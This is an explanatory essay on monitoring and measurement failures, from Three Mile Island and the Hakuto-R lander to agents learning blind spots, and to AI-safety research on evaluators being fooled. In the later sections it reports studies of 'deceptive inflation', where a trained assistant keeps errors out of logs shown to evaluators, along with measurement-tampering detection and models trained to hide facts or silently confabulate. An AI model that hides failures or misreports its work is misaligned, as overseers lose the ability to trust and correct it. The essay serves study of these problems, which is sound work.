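An instrument can also work as designed and measure the wrong thing. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release excess pressure and then failed to close, so reactor coolant kept escaping. In its report that October, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close. The operators believed the valve had closed, and the leak continued for over two hours.

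The light would have looked the same whether the valve had closed or stuck open, so it couldn't show which had happened. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and calls a "command to close" signal an inadequate proxy for the valve's position. A program that controls a computer can make the same mistake if it treats the message "request accepted" as evidence that a file was saved, instead of opening the file to check.

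Other readings could have shown that the light was wrong. According to btw.media, these included unusually hot drain pipes, rising radiation in the containment building, a filling sump and falling coolant pressure. Each might have had another explanation, but a leak through the relief valve would account for all of them.

The water level reading for the pressurizer, the vessel that regulates the coolant's pressure, did mislead the operators. The level was high, and they had learned to worry about filling the system completely, so they cut the emergency pumps' flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

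Having enough readings for a cross-check is of little use if operators don't know which ones to compare. A high water level looks reassuring by itself, but not when pressure is falling. The same combination had appeared at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident, when a relief valve also stuck open. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer and elsewhere had recognised the danger, but nobody passed the lesson to the operators at Three Mile Island. Those operators also had to deal with over 100 alarms early in the accident, several instruments had gone off their scales, and some important indicators were on the back of the control panel.

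A measurement is not always more reliable than a command. At Texas City, the outlet flow meter still showed about 4,300 barrels a day after the operator had commanded the valve to close, but the valve had closed and the meter was wrong. A disagreement between a command and a measurement is a reason to look for a third source of evidence.

### A correct reading that software rejected

Monitoring software can also make the opposite error and discard a good reading because it disagrees with a prediction. In April 2023, the Japanese company ispace tried to land its Hakuto-R Mission 1 spacecraft on the Moon. The lander slowed to less than one metre a second as planned, but it was still about five kilometres above the surface when its software estimated an altitude of zero. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

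ispace (2023) traced the error to the moment when the lander crossed the rim of a crater. The ground dropped by about three kilometres, so the measured altitude rose sharply. The measurement came from a laser rangefinder, and jatan.space's *Moon Monday #129* notes that it was correct. But the software compared it with the estimated altitude, found a larger gap than it allowed, and treated the sensor as faulty. From then on, it excluded the sensor's altitude data.

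ispace had added this filter for a good reason. If a fault had produced a wild altitude reading, acting on it could have made the lander unstable. The company had also changed the landing site after completing a major design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route. A limit that might have been sensible over flatter ground therefore excluded correct data at the crater.

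Filters like this can keep rejecting correct readings once their estimate is wrong. Suppose an altitude estimate is uncertain by 100 metres, and the software rejects readings that differ from it by more than three times that amount. If the true altitude suddenly changes by 3,000 metres, the software rejects the correct reading. Without new readings, the estimate stays wrong by about 3,000 metres, so the software rejects every later correct reading too.

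One remedy is to let the stated uncertainty grow for as long as the software accepts no readings. If the uncertainty grows by 10 metres a second in this example, the limit reaches 3,000 metres after 90 seconds, and the software starts accepting the rangefinder's readings again. But it would also start accepting readings from a broken rangefinder.

### Trusting the sensor or the model

At the Texas City refinery, the operator trusted a faulty gauge when a simple model of the flows would have contradicted it. The Hakuto-R lander's software relied on a faulty estimate and excluded a sensor that was reading correctly. A rule that always favoured sensors over models, or models over sensors, would have helped in only one of these cases.

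A common way to combine the two is to weight each by its uncertainty:

new estimate = old estimate + *K* × (reading − old estimate), where *K* = *P* ÷ (*P* + *R*).

*P* is the variance of the estimate's error and *R* the variance of the sensor's error. If the estimate is uncertain by 100 metres and the sensor by 10, *K* is 0.99 and the result depends almost entirely on the sensor. If the software wrongly takes the estimate's uncertainty to be 1 metre, *K* falls to 0.01 and the sensor has almost no effect. The formula is reliable only if both variances are accurate, and it doesn't account for a sensor that is usually accurate but occasionally fails completely.

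For such a sensor, the monitor has to compare how likely each explanation of the disagreement is. Suppose a rangefinder produces a false three-kilometre jump on one landing in 1,000, and one route in 100 crosses a cliff that is missing from the lander's model. If the altitude suddenly jumps, a real cliff is about ten times as likely as a faulty sensor. If better surveys reduce the share of routes with such a cliff to one in 100,000, a faulty sensor is 100 times as likely as a real cliff. A limit suited to one route can therefore be badly wrong for another, so engineers need to reset it when they move the landing site.

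Further readings can help to separate the explanations, because a momentary glitch will disappear from them and a real drop in the ground will not. But a false reading also persists if the sensor has jumped to a new wrong value, so persistence is weaker evidence than a second instrument. Hakuto-R's lander also kept descending after its estimated altitude had reached zero, which would have been impossible if it were already on the surface. At one metre a second, the estimate would have implied that it was 60 metres underground after a minute. Software that had kept both explanations could have used this contradiction to return to the one it had rejected, provided its speed estimate was still accurate.

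The choice also depends on how much harm each mistake would do and how much time is left. The Texas City crew could have stopped the feed while someone checked the level, though this would have caused a delay. A lander that is burning fuel can't pause, so its engineers must decide in advance how it should handle conflicting readings. They have reason to be cautious about sensors. ispace's second lander was lost in June 2025, and Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again* reports that the company identified problems with the lander's speed and an altitude sensor.

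### Learning the relationships from plant records

An engineer can write down the flow balance for one tank, but a large plant may have thousands of instruments whose readings depend on one another in ways nobody has worked out. A learned detector estimates those relationships from records of normal operation. One of the simplest methods, principal component analysis, finds the directions in which the readings usually vary together and measures how far a new set of readings lies from them.

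Suppose two flow meters on the same pipe normally agree, whatever the flow. Plotted against each other, their readings lie along a diagonal line. Readings of 110 and 100 are about 7 units from that line, and this distance is the learned residual. The method learns that the two meters should match without being given that rule. Neural networks can learn more complicated relationships, for example by predicting each reading from all the others.

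The U.S. Chemical Safety Board examined 19 startups of the Texas City tower from the five years before the explosion, and most had departed from the written procedure. In the majority, the liquid returning from the furnace had warmed by more than 100°F (56°C) an hour, twice the permitted rate. On the day of the explosion, it warmed by 73°F (41°C) an hour, which was also above the limit. A detector that treated the earlier startups as normal would have rated that day's heating rate as unusually low.

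The level gauge's failure might have been harder to detect. If the gauge had also been submerged in earlier startups, its reading would have fallen then too as the liquid warmed. A network that learned to predict the reading from the temperature could have expected the same fall on 23 March, and the gauge's residual would have been close to zero. The operator had learned from similar experience. He had run four startups in five years and could not remember one in which the level was as low as the 50% that the procedure required.

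Building in conservation of mass guards against this, because the law holds however often a faulty gauge shows liquid disappearing. The learned part can estimate what the law leaves out, such as the volume of the pipes and the usual error of each meter. At Texas City, for example, records from the outlet meter with the valve closed might have revealed that it was falsely showing a flow of roughly 4,000 barrels a day. The detector also needs a record of past flows, because the feed rate at 11:16 a.m. was ordinary and the danger lay in the total accumulated since 9:51.

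Engineers can also train a detector on artificial sensor faults. They take a record of normal operation, replace one instrument's readings with frozen or slowly drifting values, and train the detector to identify that instrument. Because they know which instrument they altered, they have correct labels without having to wait for accidents. But if they only alter one instrument at a time, the detector can learn that the majority is always right, when the majority may be wrong if a common cause makes several instruments fail together.

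Training on combinations of faults would correct this, but even 100 instruments form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Maintenance records can narrow the choice to instruments that share a power supply, a calibration procedure or a set of valves. At Texas City, grouping instruments this way would have put the level gauge, the sight glass and the separate alarm together, and a detector trained to work without all three would have had to rely on flow measurements.

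## Learning blind spots from a teacher who sees more

Engineers can label the gauge faults they introduce themselves, but not a hazard they never thought of. A teacher may be able to label that hazard, where a teacher is any person, sensor or program that detects more than the agent and supplies labels for its training. For example, a driving instructor will notice an ambulance that a driving agent has no feature to represent, and can tell the agent that it should have pulled over.

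Ramakrishnan and colleagues use such labels to train a second model that predicts where the agent's action might be unacceptable, so that the agent can ask for help there. They leave the agent's policy unchanged because correcting it can backfire. The agent can't tell a street with an ambulance from one without, so if it learned to pull over for ambulances, it would pull over on ordinary streets too.

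### What one label can prove

Let *s* be a state as the agent sees it and *π*(*s*) the action it takes there. The teacher sees the real situation *w*, and *A*(*w*, *a*) is 1 if the teacher finds action *a* unacceptable in that situation and 0 otherwise. In this notation, *s* is a blind spot, as defined earlier, if

*A*(*w*, *π*(*s*)) = 1 for at least one real situation *w* that looks like *s* to the agent.

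A single "unacceptable" label therefore proves that a state is a blind spot, but a state with only "safe" labels could still be one, however many it has, because the teacher may not yet have encountered a situation in which the action is wrong.

Safe labels are still evidence that a state isn't a blind spot. Suppose 10% of the states an agent can distinguish are blind spots, and the dangerous situation comes up on one in 200 visits to each blind spot. A blind spot would then get 100 safe labels in a row about 61% of the time, so those 100 labels lower the probability that a state is a blind spot only from 10% to about 6%. After 1,000 safe labels, the probability is below 0.1%. But if the dangerous situation comes up on one visit in 10,000, then 1,000 safe labels leave the probability at about 9%. The agent can't tell from the safe labels which rate applies.

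The definition also ignores how likely the dangerous situation is. Carbon monoxide could be present in any room, so every reading of a household smoke alarm counts as a blind spot. That is correct, but a label that applies to every reading can't help the household decide when to worry.

### From labels to requests for help

A teacher can supply labels by correcting the agent as it acts or by demonstrating the task. Demonstrations are usually easier to get, but their labels are less reliable. If the teacher steers left where the agent would have steered right, the agent's choice may have been a mistake, or both actions may have been fine.

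Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a 1979 method for pooling unreliable judgements, to combine the labels for each state. The algorithm first makes a rough guess at whether each state is a blind spot, based on the share of its labels that are "unacceptable". From this guess it estimates how common blind spots are and how often blind spots and other states receive each label. It then uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the results stabilise.

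Suppose the algorithm estimates that 10% of states are blind spots, and that "unacceptable" labels appear 30% of the time for blind spots and 5% of the time for safe states. If a state has three "unacceptable" labels out of ten, the probability that it is a blind spot is about 74%, because that result is about 25 times as likely for a blind spot as for a safe state. A majority vote would classify the state as safe. The algorithm can be more accurate with corrections, because a safe state then never gets an "unacceptable" label, so one such label is enough to identify a blind spot.

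The researchers then train a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict blind spots in states the teacher never labelled, based on the features the agent has. Blind spots are rare, so a classifier could usually be right by calling every state safe. To keep the forest from learning to do this, the researchers repeat the blind-spot examples until the two classes are equally common in training. The forest then flags too many states, so they use held-out data to set a threshold that flags about the right share. In use, the agent follows its own policy except in flagged states, where it asks the teacher what to do.

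### Why it matters where the teacher looks

The researchers tested this on two simple games with simulated teachers. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. It trained in a version where all fruit was good. In the test version, some of the fruit on the right was bad, and the agent lost 100 points for being directly underneath it. The agent's input did not include the type of fruit.

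The classifier's F1 score combines the share of real blind spots it flags with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The classifier scored 0.994 on unlabelled states when a strict teacher, who accepted only the best action, labelled randomly chosen states, but 0.461 when the same teacher corrected the agent during play.

Collecting labels for random states is unrealistic, since nobody can set up thousands of arbitrary traffic situations for an instructor to judge. A teacher can realistically correct the agent as it acts, but steps in before the agent gets into serious danger. The agent therefore gets no labels for the most dangerous states, and if it later starts in one of them, it does not know to ask for help.

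Demonstrations leave a different gap, because a good player stays away from bad fruit and the agent never sees what to do near it. *InFeR* (2025), a paper on robots that learn to navigate by camera, similarly notes that imitation learning datasets usually contain only successful runs.

The second game, a version of FlappyBird, shows how much this can matter. The agent flies a bird between pipes and can't see whether they are steel or copper. The agent loses 100 points for flying high near certain copper pipes. The table gives the results with a lenient teacher, who rejected only clearly worse actions.

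| How the agent decides when to ask for help | Reward | How often it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Blind spots learned from corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Blind spots learned from demonstrations | −186 | 23% |
| Blind spots learned from demonstrations, after the teacher reviews each difference | −373 | 5% |
| Always asks | +13 | 100% |

Corrections closed about 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, though the agent asked in only 14% of states. In the fourth row, more accurate labels surprisingly made the agent do worse than if it had never asked. The teacher began by flying low, while the agent would have flown high. On review, the lenient teacher judged the agent's choice acceptable at that point, so those early states were labeled "safe". The agent then flew high without asking and reached states that no demonstration had covered. Without the review, it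 would have treated the disagreement as a warning and asked for help early.

A later paper, *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020), offers a way to learn more from corrections. The agent learns from its records how one state leads to another. When the teacher stops it, the agent marks the current state as dangerous, along with the states it would probably have reached next. In the game Catcher, this worked about as well as letting the agent make its mistakes uncorrected, and leaving mistakes uncorrected would be unacceptable outside a game. However, the method also marks some safe states as dangerous.

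The same paper found that a better classifier does not guarantee a better result. In Catcher, replacing a perfect player's demonstrations with those of a teacher who chose acceptable actions at random made the labels easier to separate and raised the classifier's AUROC from 0.6 to 0.96, but the agent's reward fell from about 45 to −10. The algorithm had underestimated how common blind spots were, so it set the threshold too high and the agent asked for help about half as often. Taking a third of the labels from a perfect player, and using them only to estimate how common blind spots were, recovered much of the loss.

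None of these experiments used human teachers. A person takes time to react, so their correction may arrive several steps after the mistake, and the agent has to work out which action it refers to. *AVERT-VLN* (2026) addresses a version of this problem in agents that follow written directions through a building. A separate monitor compares the agent's progress with its instructions, stops it if the two don't match, and calls in a person. The monitor's outputs also help locate the decision where the agent went off course, and later training concentrates on that decision.

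### The clue the agent must already have

This approach assumes that blind spots are correlated with features the agent can see, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge. In Catcher, the agent can't see that a fruit is bad, but it can see that the fruit is on the right-hand side, where all the bad ones fall.

A driving agent that has no concept of an ambulance may still register a vehicle's size and colour. Suppose one vehicle in 500 is an ambulance, and 80% of ambulances are large and white, compared with 2% of other vehicles. If the agent asks for help whenever it meets a large white vehicle, it will ask about one vehicle in 46 and cover 80% of the ambulances. Only about 7% of its requests will involve an ambulance, but that may be acceptable. If ambulances were no more likely than other vehicles to be large and white, asking about the same number of vehicles would cover only about 2%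 of the ambulances.

The agent learns from the teacher's labels which of its existing features signal trouble, but it doesn't gain a new sense. Labels can't help with a hazard that leaves the whole observation history unchanged, because the agent has no feature that indicates it.

### Teachers with blind spots of their own

Human teachers miss things too. In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) consider an agent that trained in a simulator with cars and trucks but no ambulances. It works with a person who understands ambulances but has little experience of driving among trucks. The aim is to give control at each moment to whichever of them is more competent.

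In this study the agent's sensors do register ambulances, but it learned to ignore the relevant features because they never mattered in the simulator. To find out which of the ignored features the person relies on, the agent first builds a model that predicts the person's actions, then removes each of these features that the model doesn't need. When the agent and the person would act differently, the agent probably has a blind spot if one of the remaining features is present. Otherwise, the person probably made a mistake.

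The agent trains one classifier for its own blind spots and another for the person's, and control goes to whichever is less likely to be in a blind spot. This did almost as well as the best possible way of dividing control in both test domains, a simple driving task and a version of Catcher. Selecting features was essential because the trees were green in the simulator and red on the test roads. Without this step, the agent took red trees as a sign of danger and handed over control all the time, a mistake that a novelty detector would also make.

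The study does not handle situations that are blind spots for both the agent and the person. Its calculation divides all states into three groups: those where only the agent needs help, those where only the person does, and those where neither does. The three shares must add up to one, which leaves out hazards that both miss.

An observer who knows the true state of the world can also infer from someone's mistakes what they can't see. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) tested this on an agent that had to collect green objects and avoid red ones but could not tell the colours apart. After 100 observed actions, the method gave a 70% probability to the correct explanation, that the agent saw position but not colour. It was much worse at estimating how often the agent slipped, inferring 40% when the true figure was 10%. Another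 experiment involved human cooks in a kitchen where salt and sugar looked identical. Blind spots and slips need different remedies, since a cook who can't tell salt from sugar needs labels on the jars, while one who forgets an ingredient needs practice or a reminder.

### A sensor that is there only for training

A second sensor can replace the human teacher and produce millions of labels. *IVOA* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2019), short for "introspective vision for obstacle avoidance", used one on a small wheeled robot. The robot finds obstacles by stereo vision, which estimates distance by matching points between two cameras. Stereo vision can fail on a blank wall, which has nothing to match, and on a shiny floor, where a reflection can look like a hole.

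For training, they added a Kinect depth sensor. Software then checked points on the ground ahead of the robot and recorded whether each system found the space around them free, which gives four possible outcomes for each point.

| Depth sensor | Stereo vision | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Free | Correctly found clear |
| Free | Obstacle | False alarm |
| Obstacle | Free | Missed obstacle |
| Obstacle | Obstacle | Correctly found obstacle |

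Each label goes with the small patch of camera image around that point. A neural network then learns to predict the label from the patch alone. After training, engineers can remove the depth sensor or copy the network to robots without one.

The robot covered more than 1.4 kilometres indoors and outdoors, yielding about six million patches. Rabiee and Biswas measured the network's uncertainty by running each patch through it 20 times, with different neurons switched off at random, and checking how much the answers varied. When they dropped the least certain 30% of patches, average accuracy across the four labels was above 96%, about six percentage points higher than with all patches included. A robot that used this filter would have to treat the dropped patches as unknown.

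The network gives the robot information that the stereo system lacks about where its vision is likely to fail. When the robot faces a blank wall and the stereo system reports no obstacle, the network can recognise from the blankness, which the camera does register, that such reports are often wrong. The vehicle in the fog needs the same kind of knowledge about its own sensors. The network also has to be trained on the errors of the particular program it monitors. A second stereo program detected the blank wall that the first had missed, and a network trained on the second program's errors correctly predicted no failure there.

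### Later work on learning from failures

A predicted vision error doesn't always lead to an accident, since the robot may not be heading toward the place where the error would occur. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) therefore adds a second stage that learns how likely different perception errors are to cause a navigation failure, and uses those estimates to plan routes. Splitting the problem helps because serious failures are too rare for a robot to learn about them directly from raw images.

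*DREAM* (2026) applies a related idea to lidar. Systems that label objects in lidar scans tend to repeat errors in the same conditions, so *DREAM* keeps a memory of past errors as well as of the surroundings, and uses both to interpret new scans.

Sometimes the only label is that a whole run failed. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) studies robots controlled by a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. It trains a classifier to predict failure from the model's internal activity, and compares several ways of spreading one label over many time steps. One option marks every step of a failed run as a failure, while another marks only a short window before things go wrong and treats the earlier steps as normal. Both have drawbacks when the hazard is hidden. In the rope-folding task described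 earlier, the first images of a rotated rope showed nothing unusual, so marking them as failures would train the classifier on a difference the images don't contain. Marking only the last few steps avoids this but leaves less time to react.

Rabiee and Biswas grouped their robot's predicted errors and found two main sources, reflections and dark strips at the foot of walls. *Plausible Is Not Proven* (Ali, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to test such explanations before acting on them. The researchers used measured depth to find where eight models that estimate depth from a single image go wrong, and had software assign likely causes. One common explanation was that the error lay at the edge of an object in front of something else. This label agreed fairly well with human annotations on one dataset (AUROC 0.85) and less well on another (0.69). But a simple detector of edges in depth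 did equally well, and most of the best model's errors at such edges disappeared when the researchers allowed a tolerance of two pixels. An engineer who trusted the label might try to fix a weakness that was largely a slight misalignment.

### When both sensors miss the glass

Training can reinforce a blind spot when the teacher shares it, as can happen with glass doors. *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a depth sensor can register a pane of glass as open space, which could lead a robot to drive into it. If stereo vision also misses the pane, the two readings match and the training software records a correct result. The more glass doors the robot passes in training, the more confidence the network places in stereo vision around them.

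*OptiGeo* (2026) finds the same problem in training models that estimate depth from ordinary photographs. Depth sensors often assign a pane of glass the depth of whatever is behind it, and these false values can look plausible. A model trained on them learns to reproduce the sensor's mistakes, and a larger model may only reproduce them more faithfully.

The solution is to get labels from a source that doesn't depend on light bouncing back from the glass. Zheng and colleagues calculated the true depth of glass surfaces from geometry, and *OptiGeo* uses computer-generated scenes, where the position of the glass is known exactly. *Bootstrap Perception Under Hardware Depth Failure for Indoor Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a robot that can recognise glass in camera images and mark it as an obstacle on its map, even though the lidar beam passes through it.

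Collisions can also serve as a teacher, because a robot hits glass even when its sensors miss it. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) took image sequences that ended with a simulated robot hitting something in an office and sorted them into groups without predefined categories. The groups included featureless surfaces and thin protruding objects, and several matched failure types that researchers had earlier identified by hand, such as glass doors. Collisions are easy to collect in a simulator, but they can teach a robot about glass only if the simulator includes it.

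### Rewarding the appearance of success

People who judge the work of AI systems can have the same problem as the depth sensor. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of results and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. These people often see less than the model does. For example, a user who asks an assistant to look something up online sees the answer but not the pages the assistant read.

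Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what this does to training. Let *G*(*w*) be the true value of what happened, *w*, and let *o* be what the evaluator observes. The evaluator has a belief *B*(*w* | *o*) about what really happened, so the value they assign is

apparent value of *o* = sum over *w* of *B*(*w* | *o*) × *G*(*w*).

Ordinary RLHF assumes that evaluators see everything. It therefore treats this apparent value as the true one and trains the model to increase it.

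One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and leaves a log for the user. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and an installation the assistant never attempted is worth 0. If the log shows an error, the evaluator assigns −5. If the log shows nothing, the evaluator might think there is an 80% chance that the assistant didn't try and a 20% chance that it failed and the error didn't appear, and assign −1. An assistant whose installations fail can then gain four points by keeping the errors out of the log, though the user is no better off. The gain shrinks if the evaluator is more suspicious, and disappears if they treat every log that shows nothing as a failure.

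Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy makes the evaluator overestimate the results by more than the truly best policy would, and gets a better assessment for it. The name doesn't imply that the model intends to deceive. They call the opposite problem overjustification. An assistant with a sceptical evaluator may fill the log with unwanted detail to prove that it did the work, like a student who spends a whole meeting with a supervisor on last week's progress and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if no policy both looks best to the evaluator and is truly best, the trained policy must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that each real situation always produces the same observation.

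Training could instead account for what the evaluator can't see, which helps but doesn't always recover the true values. Suppose two situations look the same to the evaluator, who considers them equally likely and assigns them an apparent value of 6. Their true values could be 6 and 6, 12 and 0, or 2 and 10. The evaluator would make the same comparisons in each case, so no amount of feedback can show which pair is correct. A policy trained on the wrong pair may seek out the situation whose true value is 0.

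In four small tests with simulated evaluators, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that was given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. The researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback had not settled which policy was best. The method also needs an accurate description of what evaluators believe when they see a particular log, which nobody has for real people. Where the feedback does determine the true values, small errors in this description cause only small errors in the result.

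A teacher who is fooled is worse than no teacher for an agent learning its blind spots. Such a teacher labels a dangerous state "safe" and may even reward the agent for going there, whereas a silent teacher only leaves the state unlabeled.

### Asking a model what it has worked out

Lang and colleagues mention another possible solution. If the model has information the evaluator lacks, the evaluator might be able to get it from the model. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center named this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In their example, a camera films a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what the camera will show after a given plan is carried out. If the plan interferes with the camera, the picture may still show the diamond after it is gone. To predict that picture correctly, the model may have to work out internally what happened to both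 the camera and the diamond.

The natural approach is to train the model to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" on examples where people know the answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes two things the model could learn from this: a "direct translator", which reports what the model's internal calculations represent, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the picture. The two give the same answer on every example that people can judge correctly, so the training labels fit both equally well. Their answers differ only where the picture misleads people, and people can't label those examples correctly.

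Even a perfect solution could recover only what the model had inferred from its inputs. A model that received the plan might have worked out that the camera image would be misleading, but if it received only the final picture, it might have no more information than the person looking at it.

### Benchmarks for corrupted measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets that researchers can use to score methods for part of this problem. Each example has a text, several measurements of whether some outcome occurred, and a hidden record of whether it did. In one dataset, the text is a short computer program in which a diamond may leave a vault, and the measurements are three properties of the vault that the program prints at the end. Some programs remove the diamond and also change what the measurements return.

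The examples are split into a trusted set, which is simple enough for people to be sure the measurements are right, and an untrusted set, which contains some unlabeled corrupted measurements. In the vault's untrusted training data, one in five examples where all three measurements indicate a diamond is a false positive. Detectors are scored by AUROC on how well they separate these false positives from real successes.

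All the methods start with a language model that can predict the measurements, including the corrupted ones. Several train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The most successful probe on two of the datasets learns from cases in which the measurements disagree. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably gone wrong, so these cases can serve as examples of corruption without anyone checking the vault. The probe learns to distinguish these cases from trusted ones, and the researchers then apply it to cases where all the measurements agree.

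Like other cross-checks between instruments, this one is no use if the measurements always fail together.

| What the detector must judge | The measurements | What Roger and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a diamond is still in a vault | Three printed properties of the vault | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Whether an AI in a story will really meet its profit target | The findings of three audits | The disagreement probe did best, and the baselines failed |
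| Whether a text meets a certain condition | Three properties of an edited version | The disagreement probe clearly beat the baselines |
| Whether a computer program is correct | The results of its test cases | The baselines did better than the new methods |

On all four datasets, the methods scored below a classifier that had learned from the true answers, which shows that much of the missing performance was achievable with the right labels. The new methods failed on the program-checking task, which is the closest to ordinary practice. However, the models were small (350 million to 7 billion parameters), and on that task they predicted even the measurements poorly. In a forum post about *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, the team described detecting such tampering as probably the most important and tractable kind of ELK problem.

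### Drawing out information that a model doesn't report

Later experiments planted information in a model and then tried to get it out. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. In a larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they had it. The most effective techniques in every setting had the model continue a reply whose opening the researchers had written, which required no access to the model's internals.

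These results are encouraging, but a planted secret is easier to look for than an unknown hazard. The researchers knew what kind of fact they were looking for and could check their answer, whereas an evaluator who doesn't suspect that a camera is wrong may not think to ask about it.

Models can also register a problem internally without mentioning it. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered models' answers while the models were still writing them. In all 19 models, the words that followed became less predictable to the model itself, which shows that the change had registered, but almost none reported any interference. When a model did remark on the oddity, it gave an innocent explanation, such as a typing error.

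Training can close this gap when correct labels exist. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers directly altered a model's internal activity, and a simple probe could detect the change at every later layer they tested. A model trained to report such changes did so in all 100 trials with a change and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without one. The labels were easy to produce because the researchers made each change themselves.

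Without such labels, progress is harder to judge. Lang and colleagues called ELK unsolved in 2024. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, an account of a competition to build lie detectors for language models, covers hundreds of detector designs tried on more than 30 datasets and describes the field as still very new.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality and telling it how well each one can check its work. In use, the model is told that its evaluator is ideal, in the hope that it will extend the pattern and report everything it has worked out. It might instead learn to imitate a very capable evaluator who can still be fooled. These two behaviors would produce the same answers at every level of checking included in training, so telling them apart would require at least one case that fools the best available evaluator and whose true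 answer is known by other means.

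## Models that answer without the input they were asked about

Questioning a model can recover only what the model has worked out from its inputs, and sometimes the input that matters never arrived. Suppose someone asks a medical chatbot what a photograph of a mole shows, but the upload fails and the chatbot receives only the question. Vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text, often describe the missing photograph anyway, even though its absence should be easy to notice. A request with no photograph never looks the same as a request with one, so the total variation distance between the two kinds of request is one, and a program that counted attachments would catch every case.

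### Descriptions of absent images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) define a mirage as an answer that describes an image the model never received, without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image is missing. They distinguish it from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a real input. To measure it, they wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays and handwriting, and sent them to models without any images. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

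The models tested were GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described an image they had not been given more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas licence plate and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

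Adding an ordinary instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The models noticed the missing image more often in the companies' own chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces that developers use. This difference disappeared when the researchers added the line "Number of attachments: 1", which imitates what software sends with a real image. A program that lost an image after writing such a line would produce the same request.

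Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to make a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, without providing any images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included heart attacks and melanoma, which need urgent treatment.

### Right answers without the picture

Checking whether the answers are correct does not reliably expose the problem. Asadi and colleagues ran four of the models on six visual benchmarks, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average.

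Luck explains only part of that. One of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, which random guessing would get right half the time. But on a set of 2,000 medical questions with five options each, random guessing would score only 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 44% without the images and 66% with them, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% without them and 78% with them. The text of the questions evidently contains a lot of clues. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

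GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks in this test when it was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. On a benchmark that covers 30 academic subjects, it did better in 23 subjects and worse in five when it wasn't told. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model answers in two ways, and that it uses fewer of the hidden clues when it is asked to guess. This is indirect evidence from a single model, but it matters to people who build benchmarks. They often use a guessing prompt to find and remove questions that a model can answer without the image, and such a prompt will miss some of them.

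### Whether newer models differ

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares how often GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 tried to answer questions about charts when the charts had been removed. GPT-5.1 attempted an answer 34% of the time and GPT-5.2 54%. When the prompt required a strict format, such as a single integer, GPT-5.1's rate stayed at 34% but GPT-5.2's rose to 89%. A reply limited to an integer has no room for a warning that the chart is missing, and GPT-5.2 followed the format more strictly than GPT-5.1.

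In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models. A quarter of the inputs paired a question with the right image. The rest paired it with a black image, a different image of the same kind, or an image from an unrelated field. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 76% of these invalid inputs without expressing uncertainty, Kimi K3 about 92% and GPT-5.4 about 97%. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Asadi and colleagues, because most of the invalid inputs contained a real image. The judge read only the reply, so it could count an accurate description of the wrong image as a failure.

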